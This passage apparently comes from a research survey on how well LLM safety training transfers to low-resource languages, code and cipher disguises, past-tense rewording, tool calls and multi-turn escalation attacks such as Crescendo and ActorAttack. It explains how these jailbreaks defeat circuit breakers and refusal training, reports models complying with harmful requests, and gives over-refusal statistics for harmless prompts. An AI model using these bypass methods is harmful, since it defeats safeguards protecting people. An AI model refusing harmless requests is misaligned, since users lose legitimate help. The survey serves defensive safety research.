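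Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, found a similar dependence on layers in eight better-resourced languages. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into separate features, and picked out the features that best predicted whether the reply would be harmful. In Llama and Gemma, languages shared these features most in the middle layers, although the features predicted the reply best in late layers. In Qwen, the languages shared more features in late layers, but English shared few with the others there. Balani and Panda's hard test on Qwen used layer 23 of 28, which may have put an English-trained probe at a disadvantage. But they found the same pattern at layer 20 of 32 in Aya, so the use of a late layer is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

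The studies therefore conflict on Amharic, but much less on whether low-resource prompts in general register as harmful inside the model. Many of these prompts carry information about harm that an English or multilingual direction can detect. This signal is weaker than in English, and it separates harmful prompts from harmless look-alikes less reliably than results on the easier tests suggest.

### What a hidden-state loss trained in English could reach

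When the harm signal is present but shifted, training in English with a hidden-state loss should affect the right states, but the model may still not refuse many prompts. HARC, for example, strengthens existing harm and refusal projections, which start out smaller for low-resource prompts. A few dozen prompts in the target language might be enough to correct the shift during training, as they were for steering. A direction pooled from several languages may also help, since removing it in Qwen and Gemma reduced refusal more than removing the English direction did.

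Where the hidden states of harmful prompts overlap with those of harmless look-alikes, stronger training would make the model refuse more of both, and tests in English would not reveal the extra refusals of harmless prompts. If a language shares almost no harm signal with English, the loss would have little signal to use. Training would first have to bring the two languages' hidden states closer together, as Bu and colleagues' consistency loss does, or teach the model more of the language.

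Qwen's remaining failures need a different fix, because adding the harmfulness direction often didn't produce a refusal even after the classifier had detected the harm. A loss that only strengthens that direction might fail too. But training can also change the later layers that turn the signal into a refusal, while steering at a single layer leaves them unchanged.

The choice of layer may also affect transfer. Middle layers look promising for Llama and Gemma because languages share more safety features there. Yang and colleagues likewise placed their classifier where hidden states group by meaning. Zou and colleagues trained Llama-3 at layers 10 and 20, near the edges of that middle range, which may have helped their circuit breakers work in other languages.

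All of these harm readings come from prompts. As happens with some jailbreaks, a harm signal that is weak in a Khmer prompt might return in the answer, especially if the model answers in English. If so, a loss that covers answers could transfer further than the prompt readings suggest.

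## Code, ciphers and tool calls

A harmful request disguised as program code can seek the same information as a plain English question, but Chua and colleagues found that it produces hidden states resembling those of a benign prompt. The answer may also be part of a program, so a loss that covers harmful answers in prose may not cover it. This makes code a harder test than most translations, which keep the form of a request.

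*Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested several kinds of training against six jailbreaks absent from the training data, including code and a cipher. On Llama-3.1-8B, representation rerouting had a low average attack success rate but still failed on 40% of the code-formatted requests. A method trained on text nearly matched that average once the training answers named the harm before refusing.

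### What training changes and what the loss measures

Two methods in this comparison, ReFT and LoFiT, look like hidden-state training because they edit a model's activations and leave its weights frozen. ReFT's learned edit, like SafeInt's, replaces a hidden state's coordinates in a small subspace. LoFiT selects a few attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens, and learns a fixed vector to add to each head's output.

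Both learn these edits from ordinary SFT on text. If $a$ stands for the outputs of the chosen heads and $v$ for the added vectors, LoFiT's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(v)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log\pi\big(y_t\mid x,y_{<t};\;a\leftarrow a+v\big)\right]$$

The formula contains no target for the activations, so two edits that give a refusal the same probability get the same loss. This is true even if one edit makes the activations for all harmful requests similar and the other only makes an apology more likely.

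| Method | What training changes | What the loss measures |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | weights | text |
| ReFT and LoFiT | an edit to activations | text |
| Representation rerouting | adapters on the weights | activations |
| SafeInt | an edit to activations | activations |

LoFiT and rerouting differ in both respects, so either difference could explain a gap between their scores. Training LoFiT's vectors with the rerouting loss would isolate the effect of the loss.

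### Six unfamiliar jailbreaks

The tests closest to the training data used plain harmful instructions from HarmBench and another collection, along with toxic messages from WildChat. The six held-out tests were PAIR, code, SelfCipher (a cipher attack), a text-completion attack, a set of chat jailbreaks, and jailbreak versions of the WildChat messages.

In the May 2025 version of the paper, LoFiT trained on ordinary refusals had an average ASR of 44.9% over the six held-out tests, compared with 7.8% for rerouting. Almost all of rerouting's failures came from code. If the average gives each test equal weight, the other five average only about 1.4%:

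$$\frac{6\times 7.8-40}{5}\approx 1.4$$

It is unclear how much of rerouting's lead over LoFiT comes from the loss. Yang and colleagues mark the rerouting model's training data as not applicable and do not say which checkpoint it started from. It may have started from a chat model that a company had already trained to refuse, and it probably learned from different examples than the LoFiT model. This comparison therefore can't replace the matched ones, in which both losses start from the same model.

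The ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an ASR of 68.5% on code. If the rerouted model started at that rate, training removed about 42% of the successful attacks, roughly half the reduction that Zou and colleagues reported for attacks in English or for translated requests. In Chua and colleagues' tests on the same model, circuit breakers removed only 21% of the successful code attacks. Rerouting did not transfer well to code, but it transferred better than text training (SFT), which made the attack more successful.

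Code may be the exception because Zou and colleagues' training answers were mostly prose, and the model may pass through different hidden states when the answer is part of a program. This explanation fits Chua and colleagues' finding that the harm signal recovered only weakly in answers to code-disguised requests. Adding harmful answers in code to the circuit-breaker set would test it directly, but code would then no longer be a held-out format.

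Yang and colleagues found that the rerouted model's output was abnormal on all 200 prompts in the cipher test, so its low ASR does not mean that it refused. Rerouting is designed to do this to harmful text, but the score would be the same if the model had lost the ability to handle that style of prompt. Testing it on harmless messages in the same style would distinguish these explanations. SelfCipher is also a poor test of real ciphers, because it leaves the text in ordinary language and only presents the conversation as being in code.

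### Naming the harm before refusing

Yang and colleagues' own proposal, concept concentration (COCA), keeps the loss but rewrites the training answers so that the model first identifies the potentially unsafe concept in a request, then judges whether it is harmful, and only then refuses or helps. For example, an ordinary refusal to write a phishing email might be a one-line apology, while the rewritten answer would first state that the request involves deceiving people to steal their passwords.

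With these answers, LoFiT's average ASR over the six jailbreaks fell from 44.9% to 10.4%. That closes 93% of the gap to rerouting:

$$\frac{44.9-10.4}{44.9-7.8}\approx 0.93$$

Both versions of LoFiT edit the same kind of activation and use the same loss, so the improvement must come from the training text. Much of LoFiT's original weakness came from what the outputs contained, which weakens any general claim that text training transfers poorly because it acts on outputs.

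The project page, *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, reports an ablation that helps explain the improvement. Replacing the specific concept in every unsafe example with one stock phrase, such as "a violation of ethical guidelines", raised the attack success rate on all the jailbreaks. The model therefore seems to benefit from working out what each request is about, and a longer refusal with a fixed preamble is not enough.

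On Qwen-2.5-7B, the rewritten answers cut the ASR from 40.0% to 16.8%, while refusals of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts fell from 32.8% to 21.2%, so the improvement did not come from refusing everything. SFT on bare refusals usually moves these two rates in opposite directions. It is encouraging that both fell, although 21.2% is still high and the test counted refusals by matching phrases.

Yang and colleagues argue that the improvement comes from a change inside the model. In their account, the boundary between harmful and harmless prompts is often curved, and naming concepts gathers the harmful prompts into a region that a flat boundary can separate. They illustrate this with a plot of hidden states at layer 16, reduced to the two dimensions along which the states vary most. The plot is weak evidence about boundaries in the full 4,096-dimensional space, because groups that overlap in two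 dimensions may be easy to separate there. For example, Wu and colleagues' classifiers separated GCG jailbreaks from harmless instructions in models without this training.

A simpler explanation is that the model's own output leads it to refuse. Once the model has written that a disguised request involves stealing passwords, every later token depends partly on that plain statement. The statement can then lead to refusal even if the hidden states of the code prompt still look benign. In terms of the conditions for transfer, the model's description of the new input evokes the trained representation, even if the input itself may not.

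*RAPO* (2026), which proposes a way of training models to reason about safety, treats each reasoning step as a concept paired with a judgement of its safety. The model uses these pairs as context to infer whether the original request is safe. On this view, the model can still comply with a harmful request if it makes too few sound judgements, and *RAPO* warns that a one-sentence judgement is not reliable against attack prompts. COCA's remaining failures are consistent with this. One Llama-3.1-8B model trained on the rewritten answers had an ASR of 2.5% on the cipher test but 17.1% on PAIR.

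The two explanations make different predictions about the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. If training reorganized the hidden states, the harm reading for code-disguised requests should already be stronger there. If the model relies on its own description, the reading should stay weak until the model names the concept.

### The impossibility theorem

Yang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why interventions on hidden states fail against unseen jailbreaks, but the theorem is false as printed. According to the theorem, except in linear settings, no method can completely remove harmful concepts from a representation while keeping useful information. If true, this would limit a large family of methods.

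It concerns an edit $r$ that changes a hidden state $v_X$ so that the result is statistically independent of a label $v_Z$, such as harmful or harmless. The cost of the edit is its distortion, the average squared distance it moves the hidden state:

$$J(r)=\mathbb{E}\,\|r(v_X)-v_X\|_M^2$$

The matrix $M$ sets how much each coordinate counts, and here they can all count equally. According to the theorem on the project page, if the hidden state carries any information about the label, every non-constant edit that makes the two independent has a higher distortion than replacing all hidden states with their average. A constant edit erases everything, so the paper concludes that perfect erasure must also destroy the useful information.

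An edit can make a hidden state independent of the harm label without making it constant. For example, let the state be $(u,z)$, where $u$ and $z$ are independent and each is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The number $z$ is the harm label and $u$ is something useful, such as whether the request is about cooking. The edit $r(u,z)=(u,0)$ removes $z$ and keeps $u$, so its output still varies with $u$ but is independent of the label.

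The edit always moves the state by a distance of 1, so its distortion is 1. The average of all the states is (0, 0), and replacing every state with it gives a distortion of $u^2+z^2=2$. The theorem requires the edit to have a distortion above 2.

That example has a flat boundary between harmful and harmless states, but the theorem also fails for boundaries that are not flat. Let the state be $(a,b)$, with each number again 1 or −1, and let a prompt be harmful when the two numbers match. The edit now replaces $b$ with 0.

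| Original state | Label | Edited state |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | harmful | (1, 0) |
| (−1, −1) | harmful | (−1, 0) |
| (1, −1) | harmless | (1, 0) |
| (−1, 1) | harmless | (−1, 0) |

The edit keeps the value of $a$ but removes all information about the label, because each edited state is equally likely to have come from a harmful or a harmless prompt. The distortion is again 1, compared with 2 for the constant.

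*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) correctly shows that, for a representation $X$ and a concept $A$ with finitely many values, an edit that erases $A$ perfectly can keep at most $H(X\mid A)$ bits of information about $X$. This is the uncertainty that remains about $X$ once $A$ is known. In both examples, the original state holds two bits, the bound is one bit, and the edit keeps exactly one. The paper notes that some distributions may not allow an edit to reach the bound, but the bound is zero only if $A$ completely determines $X$.

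Erasure can also work in practice when the useful information is separate from the concept. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) trained a nonlinear erasure method on synthetic data with known components. The concept could no longer be detected above chance, while components independent of it remained almost perfectly recoverable. Components were harder to recover the more they overlapped with the concept. Erasing the concept of harm would therefore remove more useful information where the two overlap more, as they might in chemistry or computer security.

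Finding the right edit may still be very hard. *LEACE* (2023), which solved the linear version of the problem, says that a representation could in the worst case hide a concept cryptographically, making it computationally intractable to decode. The abstract of Yang and colleagues' paper, revised in July 2026, still calls erasure without loss of useful abilities infeasible in the general nonlinear setting. The lay summary on the ICML page for *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention* calls it only difficult when concepts are entangled, which is easier to defend.

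The example with matching numbers supports a narrower version of their concern. The harmful and harmless states both average (0, 0), so a method based on the difference between the means would find no harmfulness direction, although the state determines the label exactly. Real models aren't this extreme, but a direction computed from plain English could miss a similar pattern in code.

Even a correct theorem about erasing the label would have little bearing on refusal. After the edit in the table, later layers can no longer distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, so the model could not refuse only the harmful ones. Representation rerouting leaves hidden states dependent on the label. It moves harmful states away from where they were and holds harmless ones still, which should make the two easier to distinguish.

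### Requests in the past tense

Writing a request as code changes nearly everything about how it looks, but a much smaller change, rewording it in the past tense, was enough to defeat most of the models tested in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024). GPT-3.5 Turbo reworded 100 harmful requests as questions about what people did in the past, up to 20 times each. The attack on a request counted as a success if any rewording got a harmful reply.

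The table gives ASRs in percent for five of their models. GPT-4 judged the replies in the middle three columns. Llama-3-70B judged those in the last column, with instructions that required specific harmful details.

| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense | Past tense, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 61 | 65 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0 | 74 | 59 | 51 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 5 | 25 |
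| Llama-3-8B | 0 | 27 | 11 | 9 |
| R2D2 | 23 | 98 | 94 | 56 |

These scores are not comparable with attack success rates from a single attempt. One rewording succeeded on 57% of requests to GPT-4o, and further attempts raised that to 88%. Llama-3 was also the only model with a system prompt telling it to avoid harmful answers.

R2D2 did worst under the GPT-4 judge. Its training against GCG evidently did not prepare it for a change of tense, though it already complied with 23% of direct requests. The attack also worked on o1-preview, an early model that reasons before answering, with an ASR of 78%. In summaries of its reasoning, the model often acknowledged that the request might be harmful but answered anyway because the question was historical. This behavior resembles the suppressed-refusal account of jailbreaks.

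Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that refusal transfers between languages because translations share internal representations, and fails to transfer between tenses because different tenses have distinct representations. They did not measure hidden states, and later results on Swahili and Yoruba show that transfer between languages is much less reliable than they assumed. Changing the tense may also change what the user is asking for. A history book might answer "How did people forge passports in the 1940s?", so some compliance is reasonable. The second judge's lower scores also suggest that many replies lacked usable detail.

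*PAST2HARM* (2026), which extends the attack to models that accept images, found that changing the verbs by a fixed rule worked much less well than having a language model reframe the whole request. This is some evidence that tense alone does not explain the attack's success, so past-tense rewording is better treated as a change of framing than of grammar.

SFT can teach a model to refuse harmful requests reworded in the past tense if the training data include such rewordings. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on refusals of 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 harmful requests, mixed with ordinary conversations, and tested it on the other 50 requests. They measured over-refusal on 100 harmless requests about the same topics.

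| Share of refusals in the training data | Past-tense ASR (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 74 | 3 |
| 2% | 24 | 6 |
| 5% | 0 | 22 |
| 10% | 2 | 32 |
| 30% | 0 | 61 |

Refusal transferred to new requests in the same framing, so text training taught the model something more general than the examples. But the training data had to include examples of that framing, and the model trained on the mixture that completely stopped the attack refused at least seven times as many harmless requests as the original model.

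They named representation rerouting as a possible remedy but did not test it. In the later *ASGuard* comparison, circuit breakers, which use rerouting, had little effect on Qwen and Gemma even with past-tense requests in the training data, so the remedy is not dependable. There is therefore little reason to expect rerouting trained only on direct requests to transfer reliably to past-tense ones.

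### Tool calls

A model that operates software can do harm without writing a harmful answer for the user to read. Developers describe each tool to the model as a function, and the model uses the tool by writing the function's name and its arguments, such as the recipient and message for an email tool.

Zou and colleagues wrote 100 requests for harmful actions through such calls, covering cybercrime, disinformation, fraud and harassment. They tested Llama-3-8B both when it could choose whether to make the call and when its reply had to begin with the function's name, which is equivalent to prefilling the start of an answer. GPT-4 Turbo judged the results because HarmBench's classifier was not trained on function calls.

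| Llama-3-8B | Free to refuse (%) | Forced to call (%) | Ordinary tool use (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58 | 82 | 74.8 |
| With a safety prompt | 29 | 78 | 72.0 |
| With representation rerouting | 8 | 14 | 76.0 |

The first two columns show compliance with harmful requests, and the last shows the score on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of harmless calls. Rerouting reduced compliance by 86% when the model could refuse and by 83% when it could not. With only 100 requests, the difference between 8 and 14 could be due to chance.

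The original Llama-3 complied with 58% of these tool-call requests but only 12.4% of HarmBench's plain requests. The requests and judges differ, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of format alone, but it suggests Llama-3's refusal training transferred poorly to tool calls.

The safety prompt halved compliance when the model could decide whether to call the function, but made almost no difference when the function's name was already written. The rerouted model still broke off most of these forced calls. This fits the idea that ordinary refusal acts at the start of an answer, while training with a loss on hidden states can make a model stop an answer it has already begun.

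The format itself was not held out. To their usual training data, Zou and colleagues added harmful function calls, made in three steps:

1. They took function definitions from a public dataset, Glaive Function Calling v2, and had a language model write harmful requests that would use them.
2. GPT-3.5 Turbo carried out the requests, which supplied the harmful calls.
3. They removed any example whose BLEU score against a test request exceeded 0.1, a stricter limit than the 0.3 they had used for chat.

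The original Glaive dataset served as the retain set, so the experiment tested new harmful requests in a familiar format, and the steady leaderboard score was measured on a kind of text that training had protected. A safety prompt was the only alternative method tested. A model trained with SFT to refuse the same harmful calls would have shown whether the hidden-state loss was necessary.

A held-out version of this test would be easy to run. The circuit-breaker Llama-3 from the main chat experiment was trained on the same kind of data without the function calls, so testing it on the 100 requests would measure transfer from chat to tool calls. The same test could be run on SFT and DPO models trained on the chat data.

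The result might depend on what the call contains. One of the 100 requests asks for a fraudulent email, which the model has to write in full as an argument. That email is harmful prose similar to the chat version's training data, so rerouting might interrupt it even without any tool data. A call that opens a web page or deletes a file needs only a short address or file name, which may look harmless, so rerouting would have to act on the request alone. Reporting the two kinds of call separately would show whether refusal also transfers to tool calls that don't require harmful text.

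## Conversations of several turns

A user can pursue a harmful goal through a series of messages that each look harmless. Such conversations have produced the clearest failures of transfer, for training on both hidden states and text. Zou and colleagues' argument for covering outputs had implied that they should make little difference to circuit breakers, because the model still has to write the harmful answer at the end.

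### A test with human attackers

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced testers attacked four defended versions of Llama-3-8B through a chat window. Earlier evaluations of these defences had relied mainly on single-turn attacks. Two of the four were the circuit-breaker Llama-3 and Cygnet, which combines circuit breakers with other methods. The third was trained with latent adversarial training (LAT), which teaches a model to answer safely while an adversary perturbs its hidden states. The fourth was trained with DeRTa, a text method that teaches a model to refuse partway through an answer as well as at the start.

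Up to three testers tried each of 240 HarmBench requests, working separately for at most 30 minutes per request. A jailbreak counted only if a human reviewer and GPT-4o both judged the answer harmful. For comparison, Li and colleagues ran six automated single-turn attacks and counted a request as jailbroken if any of the six worked. The figures are ASRs in percent.

| Defence | Six single-turn attacks combined | Human testers |
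|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 8.3 | 51.7 |
| LAT | 10.0 | 75.4 |
| DeRTa | 68.3 | 87.9 |
| Cygnet | not tested | 70.4 |

The testers got harmful answers from the circuit-breaker model to 124 of the 240 requests, while the six automated attacks together got harmful answers to 20. Cygnet did worse than the plain circuit-breaker model, although Zou and colleagues had reported an ASR of 0% for Cygnet on three of the same automated attacks. The circuit-breaker model had the lowest ASR in both columns, so its hidden-state training helped in conversations too.

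Besides having several turns, the human testers could notice what the model objected to and adjust, which most of the automated attacks could not do as freely. Li and colleagues warn against comparing the two directly. About 92% of the successful HarmBench jailbreaks took more than one turn, but nobody measured what the same testers could have done with a single message. The testers also didn't attack the original Llama-3, so the results don't show how much protection the defences added.

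One tester reported that after the circuit-breaker model produced gibberish, the rest of the conversation stayed broken and the tester had to restart from an earlier point. Rerouting therefore seems to persist across turns once triggered, so the successful conversations must mostly have avoided triggering it.

### Automated escalation against circuit breakers

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) provided the missing baseline in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*. They attacked both the original Llama-3 and the circuit-breaker model with Crescendo, an automated attack that starts with harmless questions and gradually escalates. They chose ten harmful goals and planned 20 attacks for each, with up to ten turns and ten retries per attack.

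The attacks succeeded 64.2% of the time against the original model and 54.2% against the circuit-breaker model, a relative reduction of only 16%. Zou and colleagues tested the same two models with almost all single-turn attacks, and the average success rate fell by 90%, from 38.1% to 3.8%.

Even the 16% depends heavily on a few goals. Two of the ten, a manual for a petrol bomb and a post promoting self-harm, account for nearly two thirds of the fall. On another goal, about converting a firearm, the circuit-breaker model did worse than the original (62.5% against 52.9%). The rates also don't fit 20 attacks per goal. For example, 7.1% is 1 in 14, so the totals seem to leave out some runs.

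A long attack gives the attacker many chances, which raises the ASR by itself. Suppose that each of 20 attempts succeeds independently 3.8% of the time. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.038)^{20}\approx 0.54$$

The match with 54.2% is a coincidence, because the early turns of an attack don't ask for anything harmful and the attempts aren't independent. But the calculation shows how a model could keep its single-turn robustness and still fail in half of all long attacks. The same calculation for the original Llama-3, at 38.1% per attempt, gives almost 100%, far above the 64.2% that Bullwinkel and colleagues measured. Repeated attempts may therefore explain why 54.2% is much higher than 3.8%, but they can't explain why the circuit-breaker model did only slightly better than the original.

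*MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, reports that the gap in attack success rate between multi-turn and single-turn versions of the same harmful goals grows with the number of turns. But the benchmark groups conversations by how many turns the jailbreak needed, so the longer ones may also differ from the shorter ones in ways other than length.

### The same answer after different histories

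Bullwinkel and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the model. They took successful conversations and kept the final harmful answer fixed while varying how much of the earlier conversation came before it, so any change in the answer's hidden states had to come from the history.

To measure harm, they trained a probe on single-turn text to classify each token's hidden state as harmful or benign. The harmful examples came from Zou and colleagues' circuit-breaker set and the benign ones from the retain set, with 2,400 request-and-answer pairs from each. On single-turn tokens left out of its training, the probe's accuracy was 0.999 for the circuit-breaker model and 0.997 for the original. The measure for a conversation is then the share of the answer's tokens that the probe $g$ labels harmful:

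$$p_k=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\mathbf{1}\big[g(h^{(\ell,t)}(x_k))=\text{harmful}\big]$$

Here $T$ is the set of tokens in the final answer, and $x_k$ is the last $k$ turns of the conversation. With $k=1$, the model receives only the last question and its answer.

As $k$ increased, $p_k$ tended to fall in both models. In most conversations it fell sharply as soon as one earlier turn was included. The firearm conversation did not show this sharp drop, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that its kind of harm may be missing from the circuit-breaker set. With the full history included, the answer's hidden states were closer to those of benign text than to those of harmful text.

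They also changed the form of the history to find out what mattered about it:

| Text before the answer | Share of the answer's tokens classed as harmful |
|---|---|
| Full conversation | low |
| The same text in a single user message | nearly the same |
| Conversation with the model's earlier answers masked | higher in some conversations, little changed in others |
| The harmful goal as a direct request | much higher |

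The most important control here is the single-message one, which removes the boundaries between turns and the markers showing which text the model wrote. The readings barely changed and the model still generally gave the harmful answer, so the content of the history matters more than the conversation format. The masking result suggests that the model's own earlier answers sometimes help make the final one look benign.

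In these conversations, the internal states changed even though the words of the answer stayed the same. This is direct evidence against the assumption behind circuit breakers that the internal process stays the same however the user asks. A loss that reroutes the states found in single-turn examples may have little effect on different states that produce the same text.

However, the sample was only five conversations, all conducted by hand because the automated scorers' judgments of success did not always match the researchers'. All five had also succeeded against the circuit-breaker model, and an attack that triggers rerouting usually fails. Selecting only successful attacks would therefore produce some benign-looking states anyway. Readings from failed conversations would show whether a benign reading predicts success.

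The probe's accuracy is also less impressive than it looks. Training had already separated the circuit-breaker model's states on these two datasets at layer 20, the layer Bullwinkel and colleagues probed. They also appear to have split the data by token, so tokens from one answer could fall in both the training and test sets. They acknowledge that the probe may respond to some difference other than harm between single-turn text and conversations. A harmful answer after an equally long but unrelated conversation would have been a useful further control.

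### Whether the harm signal disappears

A follow-up, *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, suggests that a harm signal persists in such conversations but changes form. It studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B under three attacks: Crescendo; ActorAttack, which approaches the goal through related people and subjects; and X-Teaming, in which several AI agents plan and carry out the attack. Harmful conversations became easier to distinguish from harmless ones as they progressed, mainly in the middle and late layers. Removing the earlier turns made the two harder to distinguish.

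Bullwinkel and colleagues applied a probe trained on single turns to the tokens of the answer. The later study used the user's messages instead, and its best results came from harmfulness directions computed from the final turns of multi-turn attacks. A direction from one attack worked less well on another, and directions from different attacks had low to moderate cosine similarity. A probe trained on single requests could therefore miss harm that one trained on conversations would find.

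The follow-up also has weaknesses. The last message of an attack is often more explicit than the first, which would make harm easier to detect even if the model had accumulated nothing from earlier turns. The comparison conversations were ordinary harmless dialogues, so the directions may partly detect the style of an attack. The study did not intervene on the hidden states, so it doesn't show that the signal could restore refusal.

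Extra context alone does little to weaken refusal signals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) put one harmless exchange on a related topic before harmful requests. This reduced how often a gate based on the model's refusal signal activated from 93.0% to 89.5%. The test was minimal, and the harmful requests remained explicit. The result fits Bullwinkel and colleagues' explanation that escalation works because no single message states the harmful goal.

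### Training on multi-turn attacks

If single-turn training covers the wrong states, adding harmful material from conversations should help. In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with SFT, DPO, circuit breakers and a new hidden-state loss. They were also concerned about borderline-safe questions, such as one about the health effects of an illegal drug, because the hidden states of these questions lie close to those of harmful ones. Training that disrupts the harmful states can therefore disrupt the safe ones too.

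The X-Boundary loss has three terms. An erase term is the rerouting loss from circuit breakers, and a retain term keeps the states of harmless answers and refusals where they were. The new separation term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}}=\text{ReLU}\big(\cos(h_\theta(x^{r}),h_0(x^{b}))\big)$$

where $x^{r}$ is a harmful request followed by a refusal and $x^{b}$ is a borderline-safe question with a helpful answer. It reaches zero when the two states are at right angles. Lu, Liu and colleagues apply it to refusals because they expect the other two terms to move most harmful states towards the refusal states. Moving the refusals away from borderline-safe text should then move the harmful states away as well.

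For example, let the borderline-safe state be (3, 4) and the refusal state (4, 3). Their cosine is 24/25, so the separation loss is 0.96. Moving the refusal state to (4, −3) reduces that loss to zero but puts the state 6 units from its original position, which the retain term penalizes, so the two terms conflict on refusals. As with circuit breakers, the weights on the two terms shift towards retention during training.

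The multi-turn data came from 1,680 conversations generated by ActorAttack, so ActorAttack is a familiar attack in the results below. Crescendo is held out, as is RedQueen, in which the user claims to be preventing a crime. SFT trained on refusals in these conversations, and DPO added harmful answers as the rejected responses. For the hidden-state methods, Lu, Liu and colleagues say they added the harmful answers to the circuit-breaker set with the corresponding single-turn requests. Those methods may therefore have trained on the harmful answers without the conversations that led to them.

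The first three columns show multi-turn ASRs, and the last four show refusals of harmless prompts on four tests. All figures are percentages.

| Model and training | ActorAttack | RedQueen | Crescendo | XSTest | OKTest | OR-Bench | PHTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B, original** | 58.5 | 25.0 | 34.0 | 6.8 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 13.7 |
| SFT | 19.5 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 27.2 | 42.3 | 22.0 | 57.3 |
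| DPO | 17.5 | 5.0 | 14.0 | 20.0 | 28.3 | 17.3 | 41.0 |
| Circuit breakers | 16.5 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 23.6 | 27.7 | 36.0 | 52.0 |
| X-Boundary | 16.5 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 28.7 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B, original** | 76.0 | 39.5 | 62.0 | 6.0 | 19.3 | 1.7 | 5.6 |
| SFT | 21.0 | 6.0 | 18.0 | 46.0 | 57.7 | 29.3 | 53.7 |
| DPO | 38.0 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 21.6 | 25.7 | 11.7 | 32.3 |
| Circuit breakers | 15.5 | 5.5 | 12.0 | 20.6 | 26.0 | 34.0 | 43.7 |
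| X-Boundary | 17.5 | 7.5 | 16.0 | 10.4 | 16.7 | 5.3 | 15.0 |
| **Mistral-7B, original** | 70.0 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 10.0 | 21.0 | 4.3 | 13.0 |
| SFT | 37.5 | 22.0 | 18.0 | 53.6 | 42.0 | 29.3 | 58.7 |
| DPO | 44.5 | 19.0 | 28.0 | 25.2 | 38.7 | 20.3 | 37.7 |
| Circuit breakers | 15.0 | 11.5 | 12.0 | 45.2 | 32.3 | 55.0 | 50.0 |
| X-Boundary | 16.0 | 13.5 | 14.0 | 19.2 | 23.3 | 10.3 | 26.3 |

With this data, every method greatly reduced the ASR, including on the two attacks absent from training. On Llama-3, the text losses came within three percentage points of the hidden-state losses on ActorAttack. On Mistral, the hidden-state losses did much better on all three attacks. They also did clearly better on the larger Qwen2.5-14B, where ActorAttack succeeded 52.0% of the time after SFT, 23.5% after circuit breakers and 25.0% after X-Boundary.

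The training data differed somewhat, however. Circuit breakers and X-Boundary also used Zou and colleagues' single-turn harmful examples, while SFT and DPO combined the multi-turn data with ordinary conversations. This difference could explain some of the lead on Mistral, which started with little refusal training.

Circuit breakers and X-Boundary tie for the lowest ASR on Llama-3 under ActorAttack, at 16.5%, but circuit breakers cause much more over-refusal. Averaged over the four over-refusal tests, the circuit-breaker model refused 34.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 14.8% for the X-Boundary model and 9.4% for the original model.

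### What the data and the loss contributed

Lu, Liu and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time, which lets readers separate the effect of the data from that of the loss. Each cell in the next table gives the average ASR over the three attacks, then the average refusal rate over the four harmless tests, both in percent.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
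| Original | 39.2 / 9.4 | 59.2 / 8.2 | 53.2 / 12.1 |
| Rerouting on single-turn data | 19.8 / 17.1 | 34.8 / 12.4 | 31.3 / 24.5 |
| + multi-turn data | 9.0 / 34.8 | 11.0 / 31.0 | 12.8 / 45.6 |
| + borderline-safe data | 8.5 / 19.8 | 12.8 / 19.4 | 19.2 / 28.2 |
| + separation loss | 9.2 / 14.8 | 13.7 / 11.9 | 14.5 / 19.8 |

Rerouting with only single-turn data cut the average multi-turn ASR by 41% to 49%, much better than the 16% in Bullwinkel and colleagues' test. Even for Crescendo alone, ASR on Llama-3 fell from 34% to 18%. Bullwinkel and colleagues' version of the attack was evidently stronger, because it succeeded against the original model nearly twice as often. Single-turn hidden-state training may therefore protect against weaker conversational attacks but fail against more persistent ones.

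Adding the multi-turn data while keeping the same rerouting loss produced most of the remaining reduction in attack success rate, but roughly doubled over-refusal. The harmful answers people extract through conversation often resemble ordinary informative text, so training a model to disrupt them may also disrupt legitimate answers on the same subjects.

On Llama-3, about 15 points of X-Boundary's 20-point advantage in over-refusal came from borderline-safe examples and only 5 from the separation loss. The loss contributed more on the other two models, about 8 points on each. On Mistral, the borderline-safe examples raised the RedQueen attack success rate from 11.5% to 30.0%, and the separation loss reversed that increase.

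The researchers took the borderline-safe examples from the same source as OR-Bench and removed any that overlapped with the test. These examples helped most on OR-Bench, where they cut Llama-3's refusals from 36.0% to 11.7%. The separation loss made more difference on XSTest and OKTest, which have hand-written prompts, so its benefit appears to transfer better to unfamiliar harmless prompts. The researchers didn't use borderline-safe examples for SFT or DPO, so the experiment can't show how much these examples would have reduced over-refusal under a text loss.

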